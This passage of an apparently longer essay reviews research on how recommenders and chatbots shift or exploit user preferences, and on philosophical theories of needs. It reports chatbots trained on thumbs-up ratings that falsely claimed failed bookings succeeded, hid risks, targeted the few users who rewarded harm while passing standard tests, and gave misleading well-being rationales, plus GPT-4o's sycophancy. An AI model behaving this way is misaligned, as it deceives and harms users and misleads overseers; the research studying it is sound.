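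The penalised policy did much better by the other two standards, which is unsurprising because the researchers trained it partly on them. Its engagement was also 30% lower than the long-horizon policy's. Carroll and colleagues call that loss slight, but a company whose revenue depends on engagement might disagree. They acknowledge choosing a set-up in which a system would act on the incentive, so the result shows that ordinary training can produce this behaviour, but not how often it does.

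Their method of prediction may be more useful than the penalty. They trained a model on records of what users had seen and chosen, then used it to forecast how preferences would shift under a recommender that had not yet been deployed. A penalised policy trained only on these forecasts had a combined score of 15.52 on the three standards, compared with 16.05 for one trained on the simulated users. Like inverse reinforcement learning, the method still requires an assumption about how preferences produce choices.

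Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied chatbots in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, and used other language models to simulate its users. They then repeatedly retrained the chatbot on the simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

In one setting, a user wants to book a trip and the booking tool fails. People dislike hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through. It also learned to ask whether users were sure they wanted to go to New York in this weather. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying and instead talked users out of booking, which left them little reason to complain about the failed booking.

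In another setting, simulated users were wondering whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the chatbot learned to leave out the risks. Williams and colleagues admit that this set-up is unrealistic, but they also show that a chatbot can learn harmful behaviour when few users reward it. In simulated therapy conversations where only 2% of users gave good ratings to harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from cues in their background and behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not distinguish it from the original model.

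Most of these conversations lasted one or two turns. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to produce clearly more harm, so the experiments did not really test the strategy of slowly changing what people want, which works in the reading example.

Later work has also relied on simulated audiences. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) studies language models that compete for an audience's approval, and warns that optimised outputs could increasingly shape what people prefer. It leaves tests on real people to future work. It notes that real people might behave differently because they know things from outside the conversation and can punish a model for making things up.

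User simulators are becoming more realistic. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) starts from 636 million engagement events by 2.5 million users of a platform with Chinese-language content. It trains a language model on histories 150 steps long to predict whether a user will like, share, save, dislike or comment on the next item. Such a model can learn how people's reactions depend on what they have already seen. A developer could use it to forecast unwanted shifts in preferences, as Carroll and colleagues did with an earlier model in 2022, or to find the sequence of posts that gets the most likes, regardless of how it changes what users want.

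### Real people

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) gather evidence from psychology and economics that people partly construct their preferences as they act. After choosing between two things, people tend to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. Their preferences also vary with whether a researcher asks them to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Asking people for comparisons to train a reward model may therefore change some of the preferences those comparisons are supposed to record.

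Simple autonomous agents can also change people's behaviour. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment in which researchers placed such agents in a network of people. The agents only encouraged particular pairs to cooperate, and cooperation rose overall. This is evidence that people's behaviour changed, but their preferences may have stayed the same.

Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led language models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions. Those evaluators misjudged particular answers, and someone could presumably have corrected them by pointing out the errors. It is harder to show that an AI system has changed what people want over several months, because researchers would need to know how the same people's preferences would have changed without it. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured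 how far recommender systems manipulate preferences in practice.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found that some participants' moral judgements drifted over time, and that AI models performed much better for some groups of participants than for others. Some of the drift may be noise, and some may come from people working out what they think as they answer. The paper suggests weighting some answers more than others when people have legitimately changed their minds, and using methods that tolerate noise when they haven't. To choose between these approaches, a developer would first have to find out whether people had legitimately changed their minds.

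Nor is it obvious how long a shift would last. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models a user whose innate opinion on some issue is x₀, on a scale from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour). If the user does nothing to resist a system whose recommendations lean towards u₀, their opinion settles at

ηx₀ + (1 − η)u₀

where η is the weight their innate opinion keeps. With x₀ = 0, u₀ = 0.8 and η = 0.75, a neutral user ends up at 0.2. A user who gradually gives up the platform drifts back to 0. They drift back because the model assumes an innate opinion that never stops pulling, whereas in the reading example a single hour of the feed changes the person for good. A month away from the feed would help to show which assumption fits a given user, much as the return to the countryside does for Elster's labourer.

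### When is a change legitimate?

The same numbers could describe piano lessons instead of the feed, with months in place of hours. The first month is all scales and worth 0.6, less than a month of reading, but each later month of playing is worth 3. The piano beats reading by 27.6 to 10 when judged by current wants, but loses by 10 to 6 when judged by original wants. Most people would now side with the current wants. Carroll and colleagues likewise observe that, in Bob's case, a different story about the same model can make the influence look desirable. The mathematics alone therefore can't settle which changes are acceptable.

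*The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of online posts, argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Scoring a system by how well it satisfies people's original wants avoids the first mistake but makes the second. For example, if a system served the wants a person had at age ten for the rest of their life, it would never let them acquire a taste for anything difficult.

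One possible test is whether the person agreed to the change beforehand. Pupils sign up for piano lessons hoping to come to love playing, but few people open a feed wanting it to become hard to close. However, Charlie would probably turn down therapy that challenged his habits of thought, even if it would do him a lot of good. An earlier agreement can also conflict with what a person wants later. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to forget that and order some. An appeal to self-determination supports following either instruction.

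Asking people for their approval afterwards works less well. Bob the believer is delighted with what happened to him, much as the wife in Friedman's example would endorse her obedience.

Colburn's idea of covert influence, which he proposed for adaptive preferences, handles the booking assistant better. If users knew the assistant had brought up the weather because the booking had failed, the remark would no longer influence them. But the idea doesn't distinguish the feed from the piano, because people who know exactly how a feed hooked them may still want it, just as pianists who know how practice changed them still want to play.

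Accepting only preference changes that come from new information or careful reflection would exclude much of what people approve of in education. Kanwal and Tran cite Aristotle's view that moral education shapes desire through habit, as well as public health campaigns that try to change people's wish to smoke. Their proposal would cap how far an AI system may move people's preferences, but this would not distinguish the feed from the piano, since both move preferences equally far.

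All these tests depend on how a change came about, but the changing-reward model can represent little of this because its reward functions score actions and outcomes. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that someone who would be glad to learn to love the piano, but not to be tricked into it, can't express that directly.

One could also judge a change by whose purposes it serves. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for fitting AI systems to individuals, but concedes a risk of "preference laundering", in which a system's own objectives gradually become its users' wishes and the system then appears to be serving those wishes. The companion chatbot's maker, for example, would profit if the newcomer lost interest in other company. But piano teachers also profit from their pupils' enthusiasm, and we don't usually think worse of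 the enthusiasm for that. We need some account of what is good for people to explain why the piano serves the pupil while the chatbot may not serve the newcomer.

### Would a fixed list of needs remove the incentive?

A list of needs is one such account. Carroll and colleagues would call it a privileged reward, a single standard that scores every step regardless of what the person currently wants. Suppose an hour of reading contributes 0.5 to someone's needs and an hour of the feed contributes 0.2. Ten hours of reading then score 5 and ten hours of the feed score 2, and getting the person hooked adds nothing to the score. Scoring by the person's original wants gave the same result, but a list of needs doesn't commit the system to whatever the person wanted when training began.

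People still have to accept the things that meet their needs, however, so a system that serves needs still has reason to care what they want. The newcomer needs company. Suppose an evening at the choir meets that need fully and scores 1, while an evening with the chatbot scores 0.5. The newcomer always accepts the chatbot but agrees to the choir only three times in ten, and spends the other evenings alone, which scores 0. Over ten evenings the system can expect:

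| Plan | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Suggest the choir every evening | 10 × 0.3 = 3 |
| Offer the chatbot every evening | 10 × 0.5 = 5 |
| Spend one evening changing the newcomer's mind, then the choir every evening | 0 + 9 × 1 = 9 |

The plan that changes what the newcomer wants scores highest. Scoring the system on a list of needs removes the reward for making people easier to please, but it adds a reward for making them want particular ways of meeting those needs. Many people would welcome a gentle push towards the choir, but the system would score just as well if it shamed the newcomer into going. Adding autonomy to the list would lower the score for shaming, though somebody would still have to decide how much pressure violates autonomy.

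The designers also have to score satisfiers correctly. If they credited an evening with the chatbot as full company, ten such evenings would score 10, and no plan that included the choir could score higher. Every evening the newcomer spent looking for friends without finding any would count as a loss. If the system measured loneliness by asking the newcomer about it, teaching them to expect less company could reduce the loneliness they reported as much as providing more company would.

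Many needs are satiable, meaning that once they are fully met, more of the same adds nothing. This can weaken the incentive. If no hour in the reading example could score more than 1, the hooked user's total would fall from 27.6 to 0.6 + 9 × 1 = 9.6, just below the 10 for reading. The cap has this effect whether the scores stand for needs or for preferences, but only when the person already scores close to it. If reading were worth 0.9 an hour, its total would be 9, and the feed's 9.6 would again be higher.

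*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that a fixed encoding of values will not fit the situations an AI system itself creates, because the concepts used to express the values change their meaning. Before companion chatbots existed, someone who wrote "company" on a list of needs had no reason to say whether a machine could provide it. This objection is stronger against a list of satisfiers (ways of meeting needs) than against a list of needs, because people may need company as much as they did a century ago but now disagree about what counts as company.

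Developers would also struggle to tell from a system's stated reasons whether it was aiming at needs. Williams and colleagues trained one of their chatbots only on thumbs up and thumbs down, and it learned to encourage drug use in the users most likely to reward it. When they gave it a private scratchpad in which to reason before replying, it almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. A developer who read these notes for signs of concern about people's needs would have found many, but such notes may not reflect how a model actually arrives at its reply.

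## Where choices and ratings part from benefit

Even if a chatbot doesn't change what the newcomer wants, its developers could still learn the wrong thing from those wants. People sometimes choose differently because they know a machine will learn from the choice. They also stay online longer than they meant to, and give a thumbs up to advice that is pleasant to read but bad to follow. Developers can see the choice, the hours and the thumbs up in their data, but they have to guess which of these came with any benefit to the person.

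### Choosing as a teacher

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) used the ultimatum game to test whether people behave normally when they train an AI system. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people tend to turn down offers of less than about 30% of the total.

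In the first experiment, 213 people each responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. The researchers told 110 of them that their choices would train an AI system they would meet in a later session, and reminded them with a webcam icon in every round. The other 103 heard nothing about training. People who thought they were training a system rejected more of the unfair offers, those of $3 or less, but both groups treated offers of $4 or more alike. Whether the offer supposedly came from a person or an AI system made no detectable difference.

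These participants may have trained the system to be fair only because it would then pay them more in the later session. For a second experiment, the researchers recruited 339 people and told some of them that only other participants would meet the system they trained. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as people who expected to meet the system themselves, and both groups did so more often than the control group. According to TRIADS, the institute at Washington University in St. Louis that funded the work, the result held even when participants believed that nobody in the study would meet the system.

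Participants in these games gave up little money when they rejected an offer on principle. The researchers drew one of the 24 rounds at random and paid 5% of what the participant had earned in it, so a $3 offer was worth 15 cents if its round was drawn. Turning it down cost about 0.6 cents on average. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently with more at stake. They also didn't tell participants how the system would learn from a rejection.

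The same team reported five experiments in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024). Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to the university's account, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (WashU, 2024). This time the researchers invited people back and told them their choices would no longer train anything. Those who had trained a system before kept rejecting unfair offers. Kool told GovTech, a technology news site, that the first session had taken about five minutes and that people returned two or three days later.

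Treiman and colleagues conclude that the new behaviour had become a habit. Some participants may instead have remembered how they had played and stayed consistent, or decided after some thought that they didn't want to accept $2 out of $10. In either case, it would be odd to call their choices in the second session a distortion of what they wanted.

*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reversed the incentive. The researchers told some participants that they were training a system to respond to offers, and that they would make offers to it in a later session. By accepting a low offer, these participants would keep the money and also teach the system to accept low offers from them. People rejected unfair offers anyway. The researchers take this as a sign that people train AI systems more by intuition than by calculation, which fits Kool's earlier caution,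 in the WashU account, that participants may not have been thinking about future consequences at all.

Outside the laboratory, people see a consent notice instead of a webcam icon with every click, and many skip the notice. In *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), most participants agreed to let their choices train an AI system, and most chose not to read how the training worked. Those who agreed without reading played like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read the details rejected more unfair offers. A long notice had no more effect than a short one. Since participants chose whether to read, the readers may have cared more about fairness to begin with.

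Suppose a system learns from such data, in which 80 of every 100 users skip the notice and accept an unfair offer 60% of the time, while the other 20 read it and accept 30% of the time. The overall acceptance rate is 54%. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, the fitted utility of accepting over rejecting is +0.41 for those who skipped the notice, −0.85 for those who read it and +0.16 for everyone together. If a new privacy law led half the users to read the notice, the overall rate would fall to 45% and the fitted utility to −0.20. The system would then learn that people prefer to reject such offers, although nobody's view of money or fairness had changed.

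But it isn't obvious that a system should learn from the choices people make without an audience. Accepting $2 shows what someone will put up with, while rejecting it when teaching a machine shows what they think the machine ought to offer people. The latter may be more useful to know if the machine will make offers to thousands of people. Similarly, the newcomer might enjoy the reply that opens a new topic at eleven at night but, when they think of themselves as training a companion for other lonely people, approve of the one that says goodnight.

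Teachers can have worse motives. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter, and shut it down within 16 hours because users had deliberately taught it racist and sexist abuse. Even well-meaning teachers may disagree about what is fair in cases more complicated than splitting $10. The ultimatum experiments give developers good reason to doubt that training data record ordinary behaviour, but they don't show whether anyone is better off when the data do record it.

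### Staying longer than one would like

Guests at a party often finish a bowl of crisps that they meant only to taste. A host who sees the empty bowl and refills it may not be helping them, though refilling the salad is probably fine. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) start from this example in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* and build a mathematical model of online platforms. In the model, a company that cares only about its users' happiness still gets things wrong because it can observe only how long they stay.

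Each user in the model has an impulsive side and a reflective side. Whenever an item appeals to the impulsive side, which happens with probability p, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to stay. After each item, the reflective side remains interested with probability q, and otherwise has had enough. While it is interested, an item is worth v̄ to it on average. For every item, the model also subtracts W, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing.

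A visit therefore has a part the user wants, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and an unwanted tail, which lasts p/(1 − p) items. The user gains v̄ − W on each item in the wanted part and loses W on each item in the tail.

Average length of a visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Average benefit of a visit = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the average benefit would be negative, the reflective side foresees this and the user doesn't visit. The table compares different kinds of content, with v̄ set at 2 and W at 1.

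| Content | p | q | Items per visit | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.95 | 20 | 20 |
| Somewhat compulsive | 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | 9 |
| Very compulsive | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| As compulsive as users will bear | 0.909 | 0.9 | 20 | 0 |

The company can double the length of a visit from 10 items to 20 by making the content interesting for longer, which doubles the benefit to users, or by making it compulsive, which eliminates the benefit. The recorded visit lengths are the same either way. If the content becomes any more compulsive than in the last row, users suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that when a company can vary only p, the value that makes visits longest leaves users with no benefit.

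Some compulsive content is also better content. If each item were worth 2 + 0.4p instead of a flat 2, the benefit would rise from 10 to a peak of 11 at p = 0.5, then fall. A company that banned all compulsive content would deprive its users of that gain. Visits would be longest, at about 24 items, when p reached 0.93, but the benefit would then be back to zero.

In these formulas, the length of a visit doesn't depend on W, so long as the user visits at all. On an empty evening the lonely newcomer has little else to do, and W might be only 0.2. With very compulsive content, they would stay for 19 items and gain 16.2. Once they have friends to see and W has risen to 1, they would stay just as long but gain only 1. The length of their visits wouldn't show that the chatbot had become almost a waste of time.

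Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective side's preferences are the user's real ones, and all of this depends on that assumption. Someone might object that a person who keeps meaning to read Tolstoy but keeps watching football just prefers football. The model also doesn't measure how compulsive a real feed is, so researchers have to ask its users.

### Asking Twitter's users

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, did this with 806 users of Twitter, now called X, in February 2023. Twitter ranked tweets by how likely a person was to engage with them, for instance by replying or lingering for two minutes. A browser extension collected and hid the first ten tweets that this ranking would have shown each participant. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the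 participant followed. Participants then saw all these tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

The table compares the tweets picked by the engagement ranking with the most recent ones. It expresses each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how much the answers vary. A difference of 0.2 is usually considered small.

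| What participants reported | Engagement ranking compared with most recent |
|---|---|
| Anger in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anger in the tweet, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Across all tweets, people slightly preferred those the engagement ranking chose for them. On politics, however, it chose angrier tweets that they wanted less. Experiments inside Twitter had shown that people spend more time on the platform with this ranking than with a chronological one. Milli and colleagues conclude that the ranking serves revealed preferences better than stated ones, particularly in politics. But the extra time is for the timeline as a whole, so it doesn't show that the unwanted political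 tweets kept people there.

The researchers then built a timeline from participants' stated preferences. They scored each of a participant's roughly twenty tweets as 1 if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and kept the ten with the highest scores. The resulting timeline was happier and less angry, sad and partisan than the engagement timeline.

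Most of the political improvement came from the new timeline showing readers fewer tweets from their opponents and less hostility towards their own side. They had, in effect, asked to see fewer insults aimed at themselves. But hostility towards opponents was about as common as before, and participants felt no better about their opponents than they did with the engagement ranking.

The timeline consisted of what people said they wanted, so it is at fault only if people should hear from the other side, or if a democracy goes better when they do. Hearing from the other side might be good for the public even if no individual reader needs it.

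Changing how ties were broken removed much of the problem. With only three possible scores, many tweets tied, and the researchers had been breaking ties at random. When they broke ties against hostile tweets instead, hostility towards opponents dropped a great deal and the timeline no longer leaned further towards the reader's own side. Participants still got tweets with the same scores as before, so the new timeline was just as good by their own ratings. They had chosen from only about twenty tweets, around half of them picked for engagement, and might have welcomed civil tweets from opponents if there had been more of them.

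Milli and colleagues preregistered their comparison of the engagement and chronological timelines, but added the timeline based on stated preferences as an exploratory analysis. Their participants were also younger than Twitter users in a national survey, with 53% aged 18 to 34 compared with 33%. A larger limitation is that the study was a snapshot, so it could not show lasting effects. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram lasting up to three months found that the ranking had no significant effect on how people felt about their political opponents in general. The audit is therefore good evidence that engagement and considered judgement differ on political tweets, but weak evidence that this does lasting harm.

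### Approval for flattery

Chatbot developers ask people to rate individual replies, but these ratings have problems too. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to tell people what they want to hear sycophancy.

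OpenAI's update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. The company believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the launch, the model did well in automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it liked it, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. None of the launch checks tested for sycophancy, so OpenAI had to weigh the testers' unease against the users' approval, and it sided with the users.

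The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained had learned to exploit thumbs-up ratings from simulated users, and something like this now seemed to have happened with real ones. But OpenAI changed several things at once and called its diagnosis an early assessment, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy came from users' ratings. User feedback was also one of the reasons OpenAI reversed the update. Evidently, people could approve of single replies and still dislike the assistant that produced them. OpenAI first explained, in a statement reproduced on its user forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

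Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 chatbots for sycophancy. They used 2,000 posts from a forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that the author was at fault in every post they chose, but the chatbots took the author's side in 51% of them on average. The chatbots also endorsed the action in 47% of 6,560 statements about doing something harmful or dishonest.

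The endorsement rates include only replies that clearly affirmed the action or clearly declined to. For the typical chatbot, that was about 1,400 of the 6,560 replies, so "47% of the time" means 47% of roughly a fifth of the replies. Cheng and colleagues report that the overall finding holds when they also count implicit approval. For the quarrels, their human baseline is the vote of an online forum, which they say probably reflects American norms.

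Two experiments then tested what flattery does to people. In the first, 804 participants imagined themselves in a quarrel in which the forum had blamed them, and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 participants discussed a real quarrel from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or not. Participants rated themselves on a scale from 1 to 7.

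| Effect of the sycophantic version | Imagined quarrel | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to make up | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the replies | 9% higher | 9% higher |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic version more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained a model on these ratings would reward replies that made people less willing to apologise. The effects held across personality types and attitudes to AI, which suggests that the risk isn't limited to gullible people.

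The experiments compared two chatbots and had no group that talked to neither, so part of the difference could come from the blunter version making people more willing to apologise than they would have been on their own. Participants also reported only what they intended to do, and nobody checked what they did. Making up isn't always good for a person either. Some people who come to think they were right were right, and a few of them should probably keep away from the other person. The experiments are strong evidence that people approve of replies that harden their position in a quarrel, but less direct evidence that those people ended up worse off.

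### Rare harm and average ratings

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer AI service. It looks for signs of disempowerment, such as conversations that could badly distort a user's picture of reality. About 40% of use was for software development, where the risk was minimal. Roughly one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

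The study's estimates imply that about one in 1,300 chatbot conversations has a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 a day. Conversations in which such distortion seemed to happen were rarer.

Rates this low explain how a model can do well in a trial and still be bad for some users. A trial of 10,000 conversations would contain about eight with severe potential to distort reality. Even if all eight users switched from a thumbs down to a thumbs up, the share of approving ratings would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A developer would have to look for such conversations directly, because no one would notice them in the average.

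### Wanting a companion and doing well with one

Researchers cannot easily tell from a single conversation how a companion chatbot affects people. A better test is to randomly assign people to different chatbots, or to none, and after some weeks measure separately how much they want the chatbot and how well they are doing. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* links to a randomised trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab on the psychosocial effects of chatbots.

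Suppose researchers give one group of people who have just moved a very agreeable chatbot and another group a more reserved one. After a month, the first group's wish to keep the chatbot averages 6 out of 7 and the second group's averages 4, but loneliness has fallen equally in both. The ratings would then favour the agreeable chatbot even though loneliness fell no further in the group that used it. If loneliness had fallen further in that group, the ratings would have been a decent guide to benefit. The study would also need a third group with no chatbot, because newcomers usually make some friends in time, and the researchers might otherwise credit the chatbot with the resulting fall in loneliness.

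Random assignment determines which chatbot people get, but they still choose how long to spend with it. If those who talk to it most end up loneliest, talking to it may have isolated them, or they may have talked more because they were already lonely. To tell which, the researchers would also have to randomly assign how much time each person can spend with the chatbot.

The researchers would also need more than participants' own reports of loneliness, since reported loneliness can fall just because people expect less company. They could check the reports against how many evenings participants spend with other people, though a few people are happiest with very few such evenings.

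### Could better questions close the gap?

These studies judged choices and ratings by standards other than needs. Kleinberg and colleagues used the preferences of a person's reflective side. Milli and colleagues used people's stated opinions of tweets, and Cheng and colleagues used a forum's verdict and people's willingness to reconcile. OpenAI's standard was its published guidance for its models, which already discouraged sycophancy.

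Someone who thinks AI systems should aim at preferences can accept nearly all of this evidence and argue that the systems should aim at better-informed preferences. In the experiment on real quarrels, the researchers could tell participants how often the chatbot takes the user's side, let them read the other person's account, and then ask them to rate the conversation again. Cheng and colleagues found that the sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view, which is some reason to expect lower ratings. If the ratings fell, the original problem would have been missing information, and a system that aimed at informed preferences would avoid it. If people still preferred the flattery once they had this information, the case for withholding it would have to rest on something other than informed preferences, such as a need for lasting friendships.

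The user in Kleinberg and colleagues' model would benefit from a chance to decide in advance when to stop. More information wouldn't help, because the user's reflective side already knows about the compulsion and still can't stop it. With the very compulsive content, a visit that ended as soon as the user's interest ran out would be worth 10 instead of 1. No company can observe that moment, but even a fixed limit of ten items would raise the average benefit to about 4, despite cutting off some people who were still interested. A company that offered such a limit would be serving the preference the user had before opening the feed.

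Better preferences are harder to collect, however. Milli and colleagues note that platforms rarely learn what users say they want, through surveys or buttons such as "Do not recommend", so they mostly still rank by engagement. Platforms have even less data on what people would want if they had the facts and a month to think. A developer would have to gather considered answers from a few willing people and use them to predict everyone else's. Those volunteers may differ from the rest, as the people who read the consent notice in the ultimatum game may have differed from those who didn't.

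## What makes something a need

Suppose someone still likes a flattering chatbot after reading how often it takes its users' side. A critic who wants to withhold the flattery anyway might say that this user needs lasting friendships, even if the user doesn't want them. This claim is stronger than saying that friendships would be pleasant, and it is true only if the user would come to serious harm without them. Philosophers disagree about how such claims work, what counts as harm and which things people need.

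### In order to what?

Claims about needs often have the form "A needs X in order to Y". *Winter is coming*, a study of how laypeople think about needs, explains the three parts. A is usually a person, though it can be a household or a company. X can be a material thing or something like a personal relationship, and Y is the goal that X helps achieve.

People often say that someone needs something without saying what for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* gives the example of Mary, who needs a hat. It makes sense to ask what she needs it for, and the answer, to avoid sunburn, is informative. Hardly anyone would ask what a baby needs a clean nappy for.

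The political philosopher Brian Barry thought that every claim about what someone needs refers to a goal, stated or not, and that only the goal matters. An arsonist needs a match to start a fire, but this gives nobody a reason to hand him one. If Barry is right, an AI system that learned what people need would learn only how to reach certain goals, and somebody would still have to decide which goals were worth reaching.

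David Wiggins, another philosopher, replies that "need" has two senses. In the instrumental sense, Y can be almost anything. In the categorical sense, Y is always avoiding harm, because needing something means being unable to avoid harm without it. In *Basic needs in normative contexts*, Pölzler (2021) contrasts his need for a laptop with his need for food. He needs the laptop only because he wants to finish an article, but he would need food even if he were on a hunger strike and had no wish to eat.

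Harry Frankfurt sorts needs by how they depend on desire. Someone who needs a ticket only because they want to see a concert has a free volitional need, which would disappear if they gave up the desire. A constrained volitional need also depends on a desire, but one the person can't give up, such as an addiction. A non-volitional need, such as a sick person's need for medicine, doesn't depend on desire at all. Frankfurt thinks that people are harmed when needs of the last two kinds go unmet, and that only these needs have special moral force.

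If Frankfurt's view of addiction is right, a system aimed at needs might not ignore manufactured wants. If a companion chatbot gave the newcomer a craving they couldn't get rid of, they would need the chatbot in Frankfurt's sense, and its maker could claim a moral reason to keep supplying it. We can avoid this by defining a need as something a person must have whether or not they want it. By that definition, the newcomer doesn't need the chatbot, because they would come to no harm without it if they didn't crave it. The craving might still be a reason to withdraw the chatbot gradually.

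Fletcher, in *Needing and Necessity*, doubts that the word has two senses. He compares "Hillary needs water" with "Hillary needs 2,383 delegates to win the nomination". In both sentences, he argues, "needs" works like "must" and refers to what is necessary by some standard. The standard for the delegates is winning under the election rules, and a plausible one for the water is avoiding harm. A categorical need then looks like this:

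A needs X if, in every future in W in which A avoids serious harm, A has X

Here W is the set of futures we are prepared to consider. Fletcher concludes, against some philosophers, that needs can't be the foundation of morality, because if needs matter on account of harm, then harm is the more basic idea. A developer could accept this, since a system that kept people from serious harm would do most of what advocates of needs want. But the developer would have to define harm and choose W.

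Wiggins's account helps with W. He separates how bad the harm of going without would be from how urgent it is to prevent it. He also asks how entrenched a need is, meaning how hard it would be to change, and whether anything could substitute for what is needed. A need is vital, and matters morally, if going without would be bad, the need is entrenched, and hardly anything could replace what is missing. A need is basic if it results from a law of nature or from an unchangeable fact about the environment or the human constitution.

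If every employer in the city advertises online, the newcomer may need a phone to find work and pay the rent. The need is serious but not very entrenched, because it would disappear if employers also put up paper notices. The need for water is more entrenched, because no change to the city would remove it. The need for company is harder to classify. It is seldom urgent, because one evening alone does little harm, but years alone may do a great deal. Whether company has a substitute depends on whether a chatbot can do what friends do, which a definition can't settle.

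Philosophers also distinguish permanent needs, which they call dispositional, from pressing ones, which they call occurrent. Everybody needs sleep, but others have a reason to offer a bed only to someone who is short of it. A newcomer who has spent all day with visiting friends has a dispositional need for company but probably no occurrent one, so a system that relied only on the general list of needs would offer company at the wrong time.

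### What counts as serious harm

Len Doyal and Ian Gough published the best-known theory of needs in 1991. *Climate Change and Sustainable Welfare* (Gough, 2014) repeats their definition of serious harm as "fundamental disablement in the pursuit of one's vision of the good", whatever that vision is. Such harm is different from feeling anxious or unhappy. On this definition, the newcomer's loneliness is serious harm only once it damages their ability to pursue what they care about. A chatbot could therefore relieve the feeling of loneliness without undoing the harm.

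samsarana, the author of a blog post on needs and preferences, looks for something close to the opposite. In that post, people with unmet needs tend to feel distressed, attacked or hurt, and this helps to tell needs from preferences. A system could look for distress in what people write, which makes this sign much easier to use. It would miss people who have stopped noticing that anything is wrong, like the deprived women Sen described, and it would catch people who are upset about something trivial.

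The political philosopher David Miller argues that people are harmed if they can't live a minimally decent life in their own society. He distinguishes basic needs, which apply in any society, from societal needs, which apply only in some. Food is a basic need, while literacy is a societal need in technologically advanced societies. David Braybrooke instead asks what people must have to act as citizens, parents, householders and workers. He wants people to have a genuine choice about each role, so on his account someone who never wants children can still need what a parent needs.

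Doyal and Gough refer to people's own goals because they hoped to avoid assuming any particular view of a good life. But a person whose goals have shrunk to fit poor circumstances might pursue them successfully with little education and bad health. Newborn babies are a similar problem for any account based on goals because, as Fletcher points out, they need nourishment but have no goals yet. Doyal and Gough could reply that people need the capacity to form and pursue goals, including goals they don't have now. That reply is sensible, but it means we can't conclude from what a person currently wants that their needs are met.

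### The main lists

In the psychologist Abraham Maslow's well-known hierarchy, people attend to food and safety before love, esteem and self-actualisation. Maslow was describing drives, which are states of a person. Pölzler points out that philosophers of need are instead interested in a relation between people and their surroundings. Later writers arrived at their lists of needs in very different ways.

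Doyal and Gough identify basic needs by asking what physical and mental capacities a person must have to pursue any goal in any culture. The person has to form aims, have beliefs about how to achieve them, and act. The basic needs are therefore physical health and autonomy, by which they mean the mental competence to deliberate and choose. Doyal and Gough then use social science to add intermediate needs, such as housing and education, which make it possible to measure how well the basic needs are met.

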